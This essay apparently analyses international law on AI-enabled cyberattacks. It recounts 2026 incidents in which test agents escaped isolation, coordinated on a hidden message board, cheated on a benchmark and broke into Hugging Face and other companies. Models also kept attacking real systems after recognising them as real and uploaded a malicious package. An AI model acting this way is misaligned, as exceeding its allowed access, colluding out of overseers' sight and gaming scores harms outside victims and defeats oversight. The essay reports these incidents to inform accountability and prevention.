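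Outside investigators from the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research examined what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

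OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents generated so much activity that they took down a shared internal software service. The security team unintentionally wiped the agents' message board when it repaired and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not realize that the agents had been cooperating. By 8 July the agents had regained both the message board and internet access. The next day one of them took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

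The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find answers. Many had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days because, according to their logged reasoning, they expected the scoring program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra days of intrusion could not have raised their scores.

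They gained full control of one Hugging Face server, ran code on dozens of others and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access credentials as a precaution. Those users live in many countries, so some of the work of responding fell on people abroad.

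OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so this was mainly a domestic accident. In its first public notice and later updates (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It did not say where the account holders were. The accident matters to other countries because it did not depend on both companies being American. The agents went where they expected to find answers, and if a university in Brazil had hosted the dataset, they would presumably have gone there.

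### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model entered a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open by mistake.

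In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised at some point in each of those runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company had no connection with the exercise.

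In the accident that shows most clearly how a test can affect outside systems, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into the company's systems. Nobody had chosen the company as a target, and the model did not know it existed when it uploaded the package. Programmers around the world use the library, so any of the 15 systems could have been abroad. Anthropic did not give their locations or those of the three organisations.

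The delays in the two companies' cases look like this:

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| First entry into an outside system | 9 July | April, in the earliest cases |
| Detection by the victim | By 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack | Neither of the two victims reached had noticed |
| Discovery by the developer | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July |
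| Notice to the victim | 20 or 21 July | 27 July; the third organisation still out of reach on 30 July |
| Public disclosure by the developer | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies sent notices within days of working out what had happened, so nearly all the delay came before that. Anthropic's earliest victims went at least 12 weeks without a warning because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A duty to notify victims promptly would have helped them little without a duty to monitor the tests. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, but it had to contain the attack and announce it without knowing who was responsible.

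In July, Anthropic considered its accidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct fits what their developers intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

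### Accidents at Britain's AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an accident in its own testing of Mythos 5, in which the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic noted that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's July cases, but the safety of this test depended on the model staying within its task or on someone stopping it in time.

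The case also involves two countries regardless of who was affected, because an American company made the model and a British government body ran the test. If an agent in such a test damaged a system in a third country, that country could approach either government, but the developer's government might have known nothing about the test.

Meta and Google have also confirmed accidents, which CNN (2026) covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express (2026) in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four large developers and a government institute have reported such accidents within a few months, so the shared practice of testing attack skills with safeguards reduced is a much likelier cause than one company's carelessness.

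### What controlled tests have measured

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave each model only ten attempts, so the success rates are uncertain. K3 succeeded once, which is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45% (95% confidence interval). The strongest American models succeeded roughly six times, and six successes in ten are consistent with a rate from 26% to 88%. The gap in average progress is better evidence that K3 was behind, because the average reflects how far each attempt got.

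A low success rate protects a target only if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 22 of them has a 90% chance of getting through at least once. A real network's defenders may notice long before the 22nd attempt if they are watching. Defenders were watching at Hugging Face, but the agents still made considerable progress, although Fortune (2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed.

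ExploitGym, the test behind the OpenAI accident, measures a narrower skill. Each of its 898 tasks asks a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the accident, OpenAI's models had together answered 700 of the tasks correctly at least once. None had correctly answered the other 198, some of which may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.

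Scores can also overstate ability. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. A program that checked only for the right answer would have credited them with exploits they had never carried out. But the same agents were breaking into a real company at the time, so they were capable of real attacks even if their scores would have been faked.

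Models have improved quickly since July, and by 1 December two had solved AISI's hardest hacking test. OpenAI had already concluded, when commenting on its own accident, that the skills AISI measured in long simulated attacks carry over to real systems. The evidence supports this for cloud and software companies. None of these tests shows that a model can shut down a power station, which would require knowledge of particular equipment and, usually, a path from the office network to the controls.

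Anthropic has also tested how readily a model will do such things, rather than whether it can. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 tasks in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI accidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much. The result suggests that some accidents begin in training, months before an agent touches anyone else's network. But another language model simulated the computers, so the result is weak evidence of how often real accidents will happen.

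### Theft, scouting and disruption

Most of the known misuse is theft. Attackers copied data in the 2025 campaign, the September 2026 cases and the attacks on South Korean institutions. Scouting is the next most common misuse, and the Siemens campaign is the most serious example. The agents in the test accidents also mainly took credentials and data.

Disruption was rare in these cases and modest where it occurred. ConnectWise suspended its cloud backup service because of the attack on it. The only outage an agent is known to have caused directly was the failure of OpenAI's internal software service on 4 July. In November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, American banks and air traffic. Stanton (2026) reported at the time in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX, AI or a cyberattack. Many people thought they looked like AI attacks, partly because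 the FBI's ARTEX alert came out in the same days.

The thefts can put infrastructure at risk. Someone who has a utility's passwords and a map of its network has already done much of the preparation for an attack that stops its pumps, and can wait for a political crisis to carry it out. But most stolen data is never used in this way. The thieves in several of these cases wanted money, and a criminal who can sell payment card records has little to gain from a blackout.

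### What developers' own reports leave out

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved, and each company can see only how its own services are used. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 and suggested that other companies' models probably showed similar patterns. The public record is therefore much more detailed for crimes committed with Claude than for crimes committed with the models that the FBI found most often on attackers' ARTEX installations. The number of cases involving Anthropic's models partly reflects how much Anthropic publishes, so it does not show that those models are the most dangerous.

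Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases to publish and warned that they were not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such attacks are or whether hospitals suffer more of them than banks. Leaving out the victims' names protects them from embarrassment and further attacks. But where the company also omits the country, a foreign government cannot tell from the report whether any of its utilities were targeted, and must rely on the developer or the developer's government to tell it privately.

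First accounts can be wrong or incomplete even when a company publishes quickly. On 21 July OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". Five weeks later it disclosed that agents had been reaching the internet since May. Anthropic found its own accidents only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. It admitted that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts before then, and only after the tests had finished. Victims may not notice such accidents either, as the two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

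Outside investigators can correct some of this if the developer lets them in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Six days was long enough to establish what the agents did, but hardly why. To help establish why, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR also suggested that narrower early investigations could get the basic facts out sooner. A foreign government would most urgently need to know whether an agent had entered any systems in its country, and a developer could often work that out from its network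 logs within hours.

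## Must the developer's home state prevent harm abroad?

C's government can ask the developer whether one of its agents has entered systems in C, but it has little means of making a company in A answer, whereas A's government can order it to. International law very probably requires A to act once it knows that someone is using a model on its territory to attack C's water supply. The law is far less settled on whether A must act earlier, for example by requiring safety tests or delaying a release. The United States, home to most of the developers in the recorded cases, does not accept that states have a general legal duty of this kind.

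### Where the duty comes from

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), Britain attributed 44 deaths to the explosions, and its minesweepers cut 22 mines there three weeks later. Although nobody established who had laid the mines, the Court held Albania responsible because it had known of the minefield and warned no one. Under the judgment's central passage, reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

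Albania denied knowing about the mines. According to a summary from UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, the Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, since in its view nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government noticing. Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove knowledge. The Court also asked little of Albania, which should have announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. Giving a warning takes little effort, so a government that knows of a danger has few excuses for not giving one.

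A separate line of cases began with pollution. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter even though a private company ran it.

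In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had breached their river treaty by not properly informing Argentina, but it did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution. A state can therefore breach a duty to notify even if no harm crosses the border.

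In its 2001 articles on prevention, the International Law Commission applied the same idea to hazardous activities in general, but only where the harm would follow from an activity's physical consequences. Its example was a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war, because storing them does not cause that. A June 2001 Commission draft had also excluded harm that flows from "an intervening policy decision", but the final commentary omits those words.

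A criminal's use of a model resembles the use of the stored weapons, and an agent's escape from a test resembles the explosion. On this reading, the 2001 articles would help C after a test accident but hardly at all after a crime. Both comparisons are inexact, because explosives can go off by themselves and software has no such physical property.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding but carries great authority. The judges traced the duty to prevent environmental harm through the Trail Smelter award and the Corfu Channel judgment. They applied the duty to the climate, where the harm comes from countless sources, and rejected some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes in the Trail Smelter case.

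C could use that answer against the argument that harm from an AI model is too indirect. But the opinion concerns the environment, and a pump that criminals have switched off is not an environmental problem in the ordinary sense. C would have to persuade a court that the environmental duty is one application of a broader rule against letting serious harm cross borders. Most of the governments that took part in the climate case did rely on that rule being general.

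### How much care a state must take

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, which means that a state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm but need not succeed. A would have done its duty if it had required its developers to watch for misuse, inspected them and reacted promptly to warnings, even if the criminals had still reached C's pumps. Suppose instead that A ignored three warnings and C's engineers happened to save the pumps. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, does not regard harm as a necessary part of a breach, so on his view A would still be in breach. By contrast, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs.

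How much the home state must do depends above all on what it knows. The Corfu Channel rule applies to a state that acts "knowingly". For hazardous activities, the International Law Commission also included risks that the state should have known about. A state must continually look for such risks, although it isn't responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In the climate opinion, the Court likewise expected states to seek out the scientific information they need. A government that never investigates what its developers' models can do would therefore have a decent defence under the Corfu Channel rule but a poor one under the newer standard.

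The harm, or the risk of it, must also be significant. The Commission explained that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. Risk combines the probability of harm with its gravity, so a very small chance of moderate harm is not enough. Four days without clean water would easily qualify as significant harm. If a test agent copied a few hundred rows of a foreign company's data, the harm probably would not qualify unless the data were unusually sensitive.

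How much a state must do also depends on its resources. The Commission expected more of a rich state with a developed administration than of a poor one, though it expected even a poor state to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. The Court added in 2025 that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. The same inaction could therefore be a breach by the United States or China but excusable in a small country that merely hosts a data centre.

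The Court said a state must have laws, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. Sometimes the state must also assess the risk in advance and notify and consult the countries that may be harmed. Where private companies run the activity, the Commission considered it enough for the state to set suitable rules and apply them. The state doesn't have to run the activity or supervise every operation.

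The Court also said that current standards, which may come from non-binding norms, help determine what care a state must take. A company's voluntary promise is not law, but it therefore has an indirect legal effect as evidence of what a careful government could have required. If all the leading developers sealed their test networks and most governments recommended it, a home state that let one company leave its network open would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

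The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", and according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, the opinion applies it objectively to every state. C should be careful with the word "stringent", because the Court relied on a risk that it regarded as indisputably established, on an authoritative body of science about that risk, and on the fact that it threatens all states. Governments have no comparable shared assessment of how much a given model adds to the danger of an attack on a waterworks. The principle that care must be proportionate to risk does carry over, and the Commission had already stated it in 2001 for hazardous activities of every kind.

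### Does the duty apply to computer networks?

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, agreed on the 11 voluntary norms that United Nations members reaffirmed ten years later. The norm on territory resembles the Corfu Channel rule, but it uses "should" instead of imposing an obligation. It is also narrower because it concerns internationally wrongful acts, which as a rule only states can commit. Read literally, it would leave out the criminal group in B.

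The norms on critical infrastructure partly fill this gap. Under one, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of its obligations. Under the other, a state should respond to requests to curb malicious activity, whether or not another state is behind it. In 2021 another group of United Nations experts added that a state which learns of a wrongful operation should take reasonable steps to end it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

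Governments disagree about whether there is also a binding duty behind these norms. The Netherlands said in 2019 that there is, and that breaching it can be an internationally wrongful act. Germany and Japan took the same position in 2021, as did the African Union in 2024. They regard due diligence as a general rule that applies to computer networks as it does to rivers and straits. Japan also argued that it is often impossible to prove a government was behind an attack, and that a duty on the state where the attack originated would let the victim hold that state responsible.

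Britain and the United States said in 2021 statements that states have not yet behaved as if they were bound by a duty to prevent cyber harm abroad. Britain pointed out that governments had chosen to write the rule as a voluntary norm, which suggests they did not think it was already law. Israel had urged caution in 2020 about applying rules from environmental law to a field that private companies largely run. New Zealand said the same month that it was not yet convinced the duty exists, and that any such duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the malicious activity.

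Kreuzer identifies two further worries among states: that the duty would lead governments to treat too much of life online as a security matter, and that poorer countries could not fulfil it. The second is easier to answer, since the standard varies with a country's means. The first is harder because a government that wanted to read its citizens' messages might welcome an international duty to know what passes through its networks.

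The two camps differ mainly over method. One, which includes Britain and the United States, looks for the state practice behind customary law separately in each new field, and finds little of it for cyberattacks. The other takes a general rule that states already accept and applies it to the new field unless states have made an exception. Kreuzer combines the two approaches, partly because practice alone reveals less when powerful states prefer to keep silent about what binds them.

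For attacks that a government knows about, the second method seems better. In 1949 the Court described an obligation of "every State" and did not limit it to mines or the sea. It would be strange if Albania had to warn ships about a minefield, but A could watch an attack on a foreign hospital and say nothing because the attack ran through a data centre. The same governments also agreed that the voluntary norms do not alter their legal obligations, which weakens Britain's argument from the word "should".

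The sceptics have a stronger case against duties to regulate in advance. Those duties come mainly from environmental law, and few states have said in any detail what they would require for software. A state that persistently objects to a new customary rule while it is forming can remain exempt from it, and the United States could argue that it has objected from the start. That argument would not work against a rule that already applied to all states in 1949.

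### The argument from the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They present it as a general principle of law that applies beyond environmental matters.

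The second step is that human rights law forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily and requires it to protect their lives against others, including private companies. Courts have applied this duty to natural disasters and to dangerous sites such as waste tips, and have required states to regulate how such sites are licensed, run, secured and supervised. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The article concludes that a state must act on a grave threat from AI before anyone can prove how likely it is, but leaves open what form the regulation should take.

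The first step is contestable, as the article's footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. One scholar confines the principle to the environment, and others think it permits states to regulate but does not require them to. The International Court of Justice has since treated precaution as part of due diligence, but again for environmental harm.

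This weakness matters less for cyberattacks than for extinction, because attackers have already used models against foreign institutions and agents have escaped from tests. A government doesn't need a special principle about uncertainty to recognise a risk that has materialised. It may still need one for the most serious cases, since no AI-enabled attack is known to have cut off a town's water.

The greater difficulty is whether A owes the duty to people in C. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view and includes companies' activities. But in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to consider climate claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries. It held that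 the claimants were not within those countries' jurisdiction, even if emissions from those countries affected them.

The treaties also bind the main home states least. The United States has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights. It has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but maintains that the covenant creates no obligations to people outside US territory. China has never ratified the covenant. The article correctly responds that the right to life is also customary law, but that does not settle whether A owes it to a patient in C's hospital.

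If that obstacle were removed, the argument would support duties to protect foreign water supplies and hospitals, where an attack could kill people. It would offer little protection to a foreign bank whose customer records had been stolen. A rule between states would cover more, because a state can complain of serious economic harm without showing that anyone's life was at risk.

### An attack that the home state knows about

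Suppose that on the first day of the hypothetical attack, C's government calls A, names the developer and sends records of the agent's activity. A then has actual knowledge of the attack, the harm is clearly serious, and A can reach the company within hours. A could have the company close the accounts and preserve its logs. It could also send C the technical details and alert B. Kreuzer finds widespread support among states for a duty to act against operations that are under way or imminent. If A did nothing for four days, it would breach that duty on any view that accepts the duty exists.

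A model in a data centre in A chose each step of the attack, so A would have a weak case for objecting that nobody used its territory, even though the commands to the pumps came from machines that the criminals controlled elsewhere. The objection would be stronger if the developer's servers were in a fourth country, D. The International Law Commission gave priority to the state where the activity takes place, which would then be D, but it also expected states that share jurisdiction over an activity to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. D could have the servers disconnected, and A could give orders to the people who know how to find the accounts.

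Closing the accounts might not restore the water supply, because the group would keep its access to the utility's network. A would still have met its legal duty. If C's first message were too vague to identify a developer, A would only have to look into the report and ask C for more detail. A government could not avoid knowledge by leaving the message unread.

### General knowledge that models can be misused

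Every home state now knows that some customers will use models for attacks. This knowledge is more general than Albania's in the Corfu Channel case, where Albania knew of one minefield in one channel. If the rule from that case applied to such general knowledge, every country with a telephone network would be responsible for letting fraudsters use it. New Zealand insists on actual knowledge, which would rule out a claim based on general knowledge.

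The no-harm rule gives C a better case, if it covers software at all. It requires A to find out which activities on its territory carry a serious risk and to regulate them. A could require developers to test their models for hacking ability, investigate suspicious customers and report attacks, and it could check that they comply. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* proposes similar duties for companies that rent out computing power, including reporting defined high-risk activity and suspending specific customers.

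A ban would usually go too far. The same models also find flaws in the software that C's utility runs, so C may lose more than it gains if A bans them. The Commission meant its rules to balance the interests of the states concerned, and those include C's interest in getting its software repaired.

C would find it difficult to prove a breach here if A had any sensible system in place. California's law would count in the United States' favour, because international law treats a federation as one state, but the fact that California's law doesn't provide for warning other countries would count against the United States. A home state that had no rules and employed nobody to examine the models would be much more exposed to a claim. Even then, to get compensation for its pumps, C would have to show that reasonable rules would have made a difference.

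### The release of open weights

Before a developer releases a model's weights openly, its home state can have the model tested, demand better safeguards or delay the release. The state cannot recall the copies afterwards, so it must take nearly all of whatever care it owes before the release. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would require the state's authorisation before a hazardous activity begins. That requirement suits open weights better than a hosted model, which the developer can restrict later.

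In the case of Kimi K3, the home state was China, but the British and American governments published an assessment of the model's hacking ability a few days before its weights were due to be released. China could hardly have claimed afterwards that it had no way of knowing the findings. It is less clear whether due diligence required China to intervene. K3 was weaker than models already on the market, so the assessment was a reason to examine the release closely, but not an overwhelming reason to stop it.

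The Court held in the climate opinion that a risk may be significant because of the combined effect of many activities in several states, even when it is difficult to single out each state's share. This partly answers the argument, which developers will often make, that one more open model changes little because attackers can already download others. But the comparison with emissions is limited, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total, whereas an attacker who already has a better model gains nothing from a worse one. The duty should therefore weigh most heavily on a release that gives attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere, or makes an ability much cheaper to get.

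Open weights also help people in C who cannot afford a rented model or whom a foreign developer refuses to serve. A home state that took due diligence seriously might allow the release after giving the makers of vulnerable equipment time to fix it. After the release, it could still act against companies on its territory that rent computers to attackers, and it could tell other governments what the tests had found.

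### A test accident

Apart from cases in which A knew of an attack and did nothing, C's legal case against A is strongest after a test accident. The harm then results from the developer's test rather than a criminal's act, and the developer runs the test on its own systems, which A can inspect. Switzerland set a useful precedent after a 1986 fire at a chemical warehouse owned by Sandoz, a private company, polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence, because it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

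A might reply that it could not foresee what the agent would do. The Partnership on AI's staff write in Just Security that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and that agents may act unpredictably. But the Commission asked whether a properly informed observer would have recognised the risk, which does not require predicting each step. Probably nobody expected Claude Mythos 5 to upload a malicious package to a public software library, but it was foreseeable that an agent told to break into computers might break into the wrong ones if its network had an opening.

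Home states should also now know that developers' test networks can be dangerous. In the Commission's example, running a safe reservoir becomes an activity that involves risk once an earthquake makes it dangerous or new research reveals a weakness. After accidents at four large developers and at Britain's AI Security Institute, no home state can say it has no reason to inspect test networks, as a government might have said before July 2026. It could reasonably require sealed networks, live monitoring, an automatic way to cut the connection, and quick reports that it passes on to the countries concerned.

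The known accidents did limited damage, and most of them might fall short of significant harm, but the duty of prevention depends on the risk rather than on past damage. The home state would also have no defence in the fact that the first victim was at home, as Hugging Face was. The Commission excluded only activities that could not possibly harm another country, and an agent with an open internet connection could do so. When a government body runs the test itself, as in the British case, the affected state can complain about the government's own conduct as well as its supervision of others.

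### Does the power to restrict a model prove capacity?

The American export directive of June 2026 suggests that a government can keep foreigners from using a model. A government that can do this can hardly claim that it has no power over the developer. This weakens one possible excuse, but it does not show that the government could have prevented a particular attack. To do that, the government would also have to find the attackers among the developer's customers in time to stop them, which it could not do if the attack lasted four days and an order took three weeks to prepare.

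Using the power may also fail to prevent the harm. If A cut off every customer in C, the utility's own engineers would lose the model, while the criminals could return through an account in A or buy access from a reseller. An order to the developer would also not affect weights that people had already downloaded. Having the power does not prove knowledge either, just as Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew of the mines. The power is good evidence of A's capacity to take only the measures it actually makes possible, such as suspending an account that C has identified.

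If a state's duties depended on its legal powers, governments would have a reason not to give themselves any. An 1872 arbitration addressed this problem after a British shipyard built the Alabama, a warship the Confederacy used to destroy Northern merchant ships during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it had to do only what its own laws empowered it to do. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient, as the International Law Commission recalls in its commentary on the 2001 articles.

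The Alabama tribunal applied wartime neutrality rules that the two countries had agreed by treaty, so the case does not directly govern AI. Its reasoning is still persuasive. If a government could readily pass a law allowing it to suspend a dangerous account, and has had clear warning that it may need one, it should not be able to use the lack of that law as a defence. A court would have to allow the legislature time to act. A government with few technical staff and no developer of its own would have a better excuse than one that can already order a frontier company to change whom it serves.

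## When can an attack be blamed on a state, and how may the injured state respond?

If A ignores C's warnings, A is responsible for its own inaction. To blame a state for the attack itself, C must show that the attack counts as that state's own conduct (attribution) and that it broke an obligation the state owed to C. These rules come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

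Security companies use "attribution" to mean identifying the attackers. When Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, it was judging who the hackers were and who supported them. That judgement does not establish whether China is legally responsible for the campaign, because a state can sponsor a group without becoming responsible for everything the group does.

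### State bodies and people under a state's control

Under Article 4, the actions of a state's organs count as the state's own. Organs include national and regional bodies, such as ministries, armies, police forces and intelligence services. If officers of B's intelligence service had attacked the pumps, C would not need to prove that a minister had ordered the attack. Under Article 7, B would be responsible even if the officers had disobeyed instructions, as long as they were acting in their official capacity.

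Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as a state's if they acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control. According to the Commission's commentary, which the African human rights institute IHRDA reproduces, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it.

In the leading case on control, Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support. According to the International Law Commission, the Court attributed the contras' acts to the United States only in certain instances, where the United States had taken part and given directions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains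 that a state may finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan the operation as a whole without meeting this test of "effective control".

In 1999 a war crimes tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding one man's criminal responsibility and whether a war was international, not when a state must answer for a group. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to the stricter test of "effective control".

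In the invented case, C would therefore need evidence that B had ordered or run the attack on the water utility, which is usually in B's own files. Showing that B's government tolerated the criminals, or even paid them, would not be enough. Chatham House (2026) sees important limits to what international law can do about groups that hack on a state's behalf. Under Article 11, B would also be responsible if it later acknowledged the attack and adopted it as its own, but a government that used criminals to stay hidden is unlikely to do that.

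### Accidents, crimes and government work

A developer's accident normally fails these tests. No official told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and although a government can influence a company through a licence or a safety rule, that is not the same as directing a particular break-in. A criminal's misuse is even harder to attribute to the home state, because neither the government nor the developer wants it. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, an invented case about a leaked government hacking tool, divides responsibility in a similar way. It considers whether the state that made the tool failed to exercise due diligence, and whether a second state is responsible for the ransomware campaign.

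When a state organ runs a cyber operation, the operation is that state's conduct, whichever company built the model. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, an organ of the United States, to deploy Mythos for offensive operations. Nayak and colleagues note that the system's autonomy makes no difference, since neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

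A company may also carry out an operation on a government's behalf. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The companies will act under the federal government's "direction, control, and oversight", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). They will need the government's express written approval before any disruptive operation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. The United States could hardly deny that an operation approved on those terms was its own conduct under Article 8.

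Just Security found nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents. Suppose a company in the programme uses an AI agent to attack a gang in B, and the agent also breaks into a hospital's systems in C. The United States might deny responsibility by citing the Commission's commentary, which excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control. C could reply that disrupting criminals is police work, so Article 5 applies. Under that article, a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority counts as the state when it acts in that role, and Article 7 then makes the state responsible even for acts that exceed the company's instructions. C seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility for its AI agents' mistakes by hiring a contractor to run them.

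Attributing the accident at Britain's AI Security Institute to Britain requires no such argument, because a government body ran the test. Under Article 4, the agent's actions very probably count as Britain's, even though no official wanted the result. An affected state would still have to show that those actions broke a rule.

### Which rule did the attack break?

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against other states. Many governments treat a cyberattack as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of conventional force. By that test, an attack that destroys property or injures people probably qualifies, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. Its main example is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed and that damaged about 1,000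 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

If B's intelligence service had wrecked C's pumps and made residents ill, C could plausibly call that a use of force. C's case would be weaker if the pumps had stopped and then restarted without damage.

A state has a right to defend itself by force against an armed attack, which most governments consider more serious than other unlawful uses of force. Britain's examples are interference with a nuclear reactor that causes widespread loss of life, and an attack on air traffic control that brings down an airliner. Leaving one town without water for four days would probably not qualify. The United States treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, so it would claim a right of self-defence in cases where most other countries would not.

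A second rule forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other may decide freely, such as its foreign policy or its economic system. B would clearly break this rule if it stopped the pumps to make C abandon a treaty. If B's officers only wanted a ransom from the utility, they would not be trying to change any decision of C's government. But Australia also counts an operation as coercive if it effectively deprives a state of the ability to control matters "of an inherently sovereign nature", and C could argue that a public water supply is such a matter.

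There may also be a separate binding rule against attacking another country's critical infrastructure. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* considers that possibility for an attack on a power grid. So far, governments have written such a rule only as a voluntary norm, and no treaty deals specifically with cyber operations between states.

### The dispute over sovereignty

Most of the recorded operations were thefts or scouting. They caused no physical damage and forced no government to do anything, so whether they broke international law depends largely on whether a state's sovereignty over its territory alone legally protects its networks. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sets out the three main answers governments have given.

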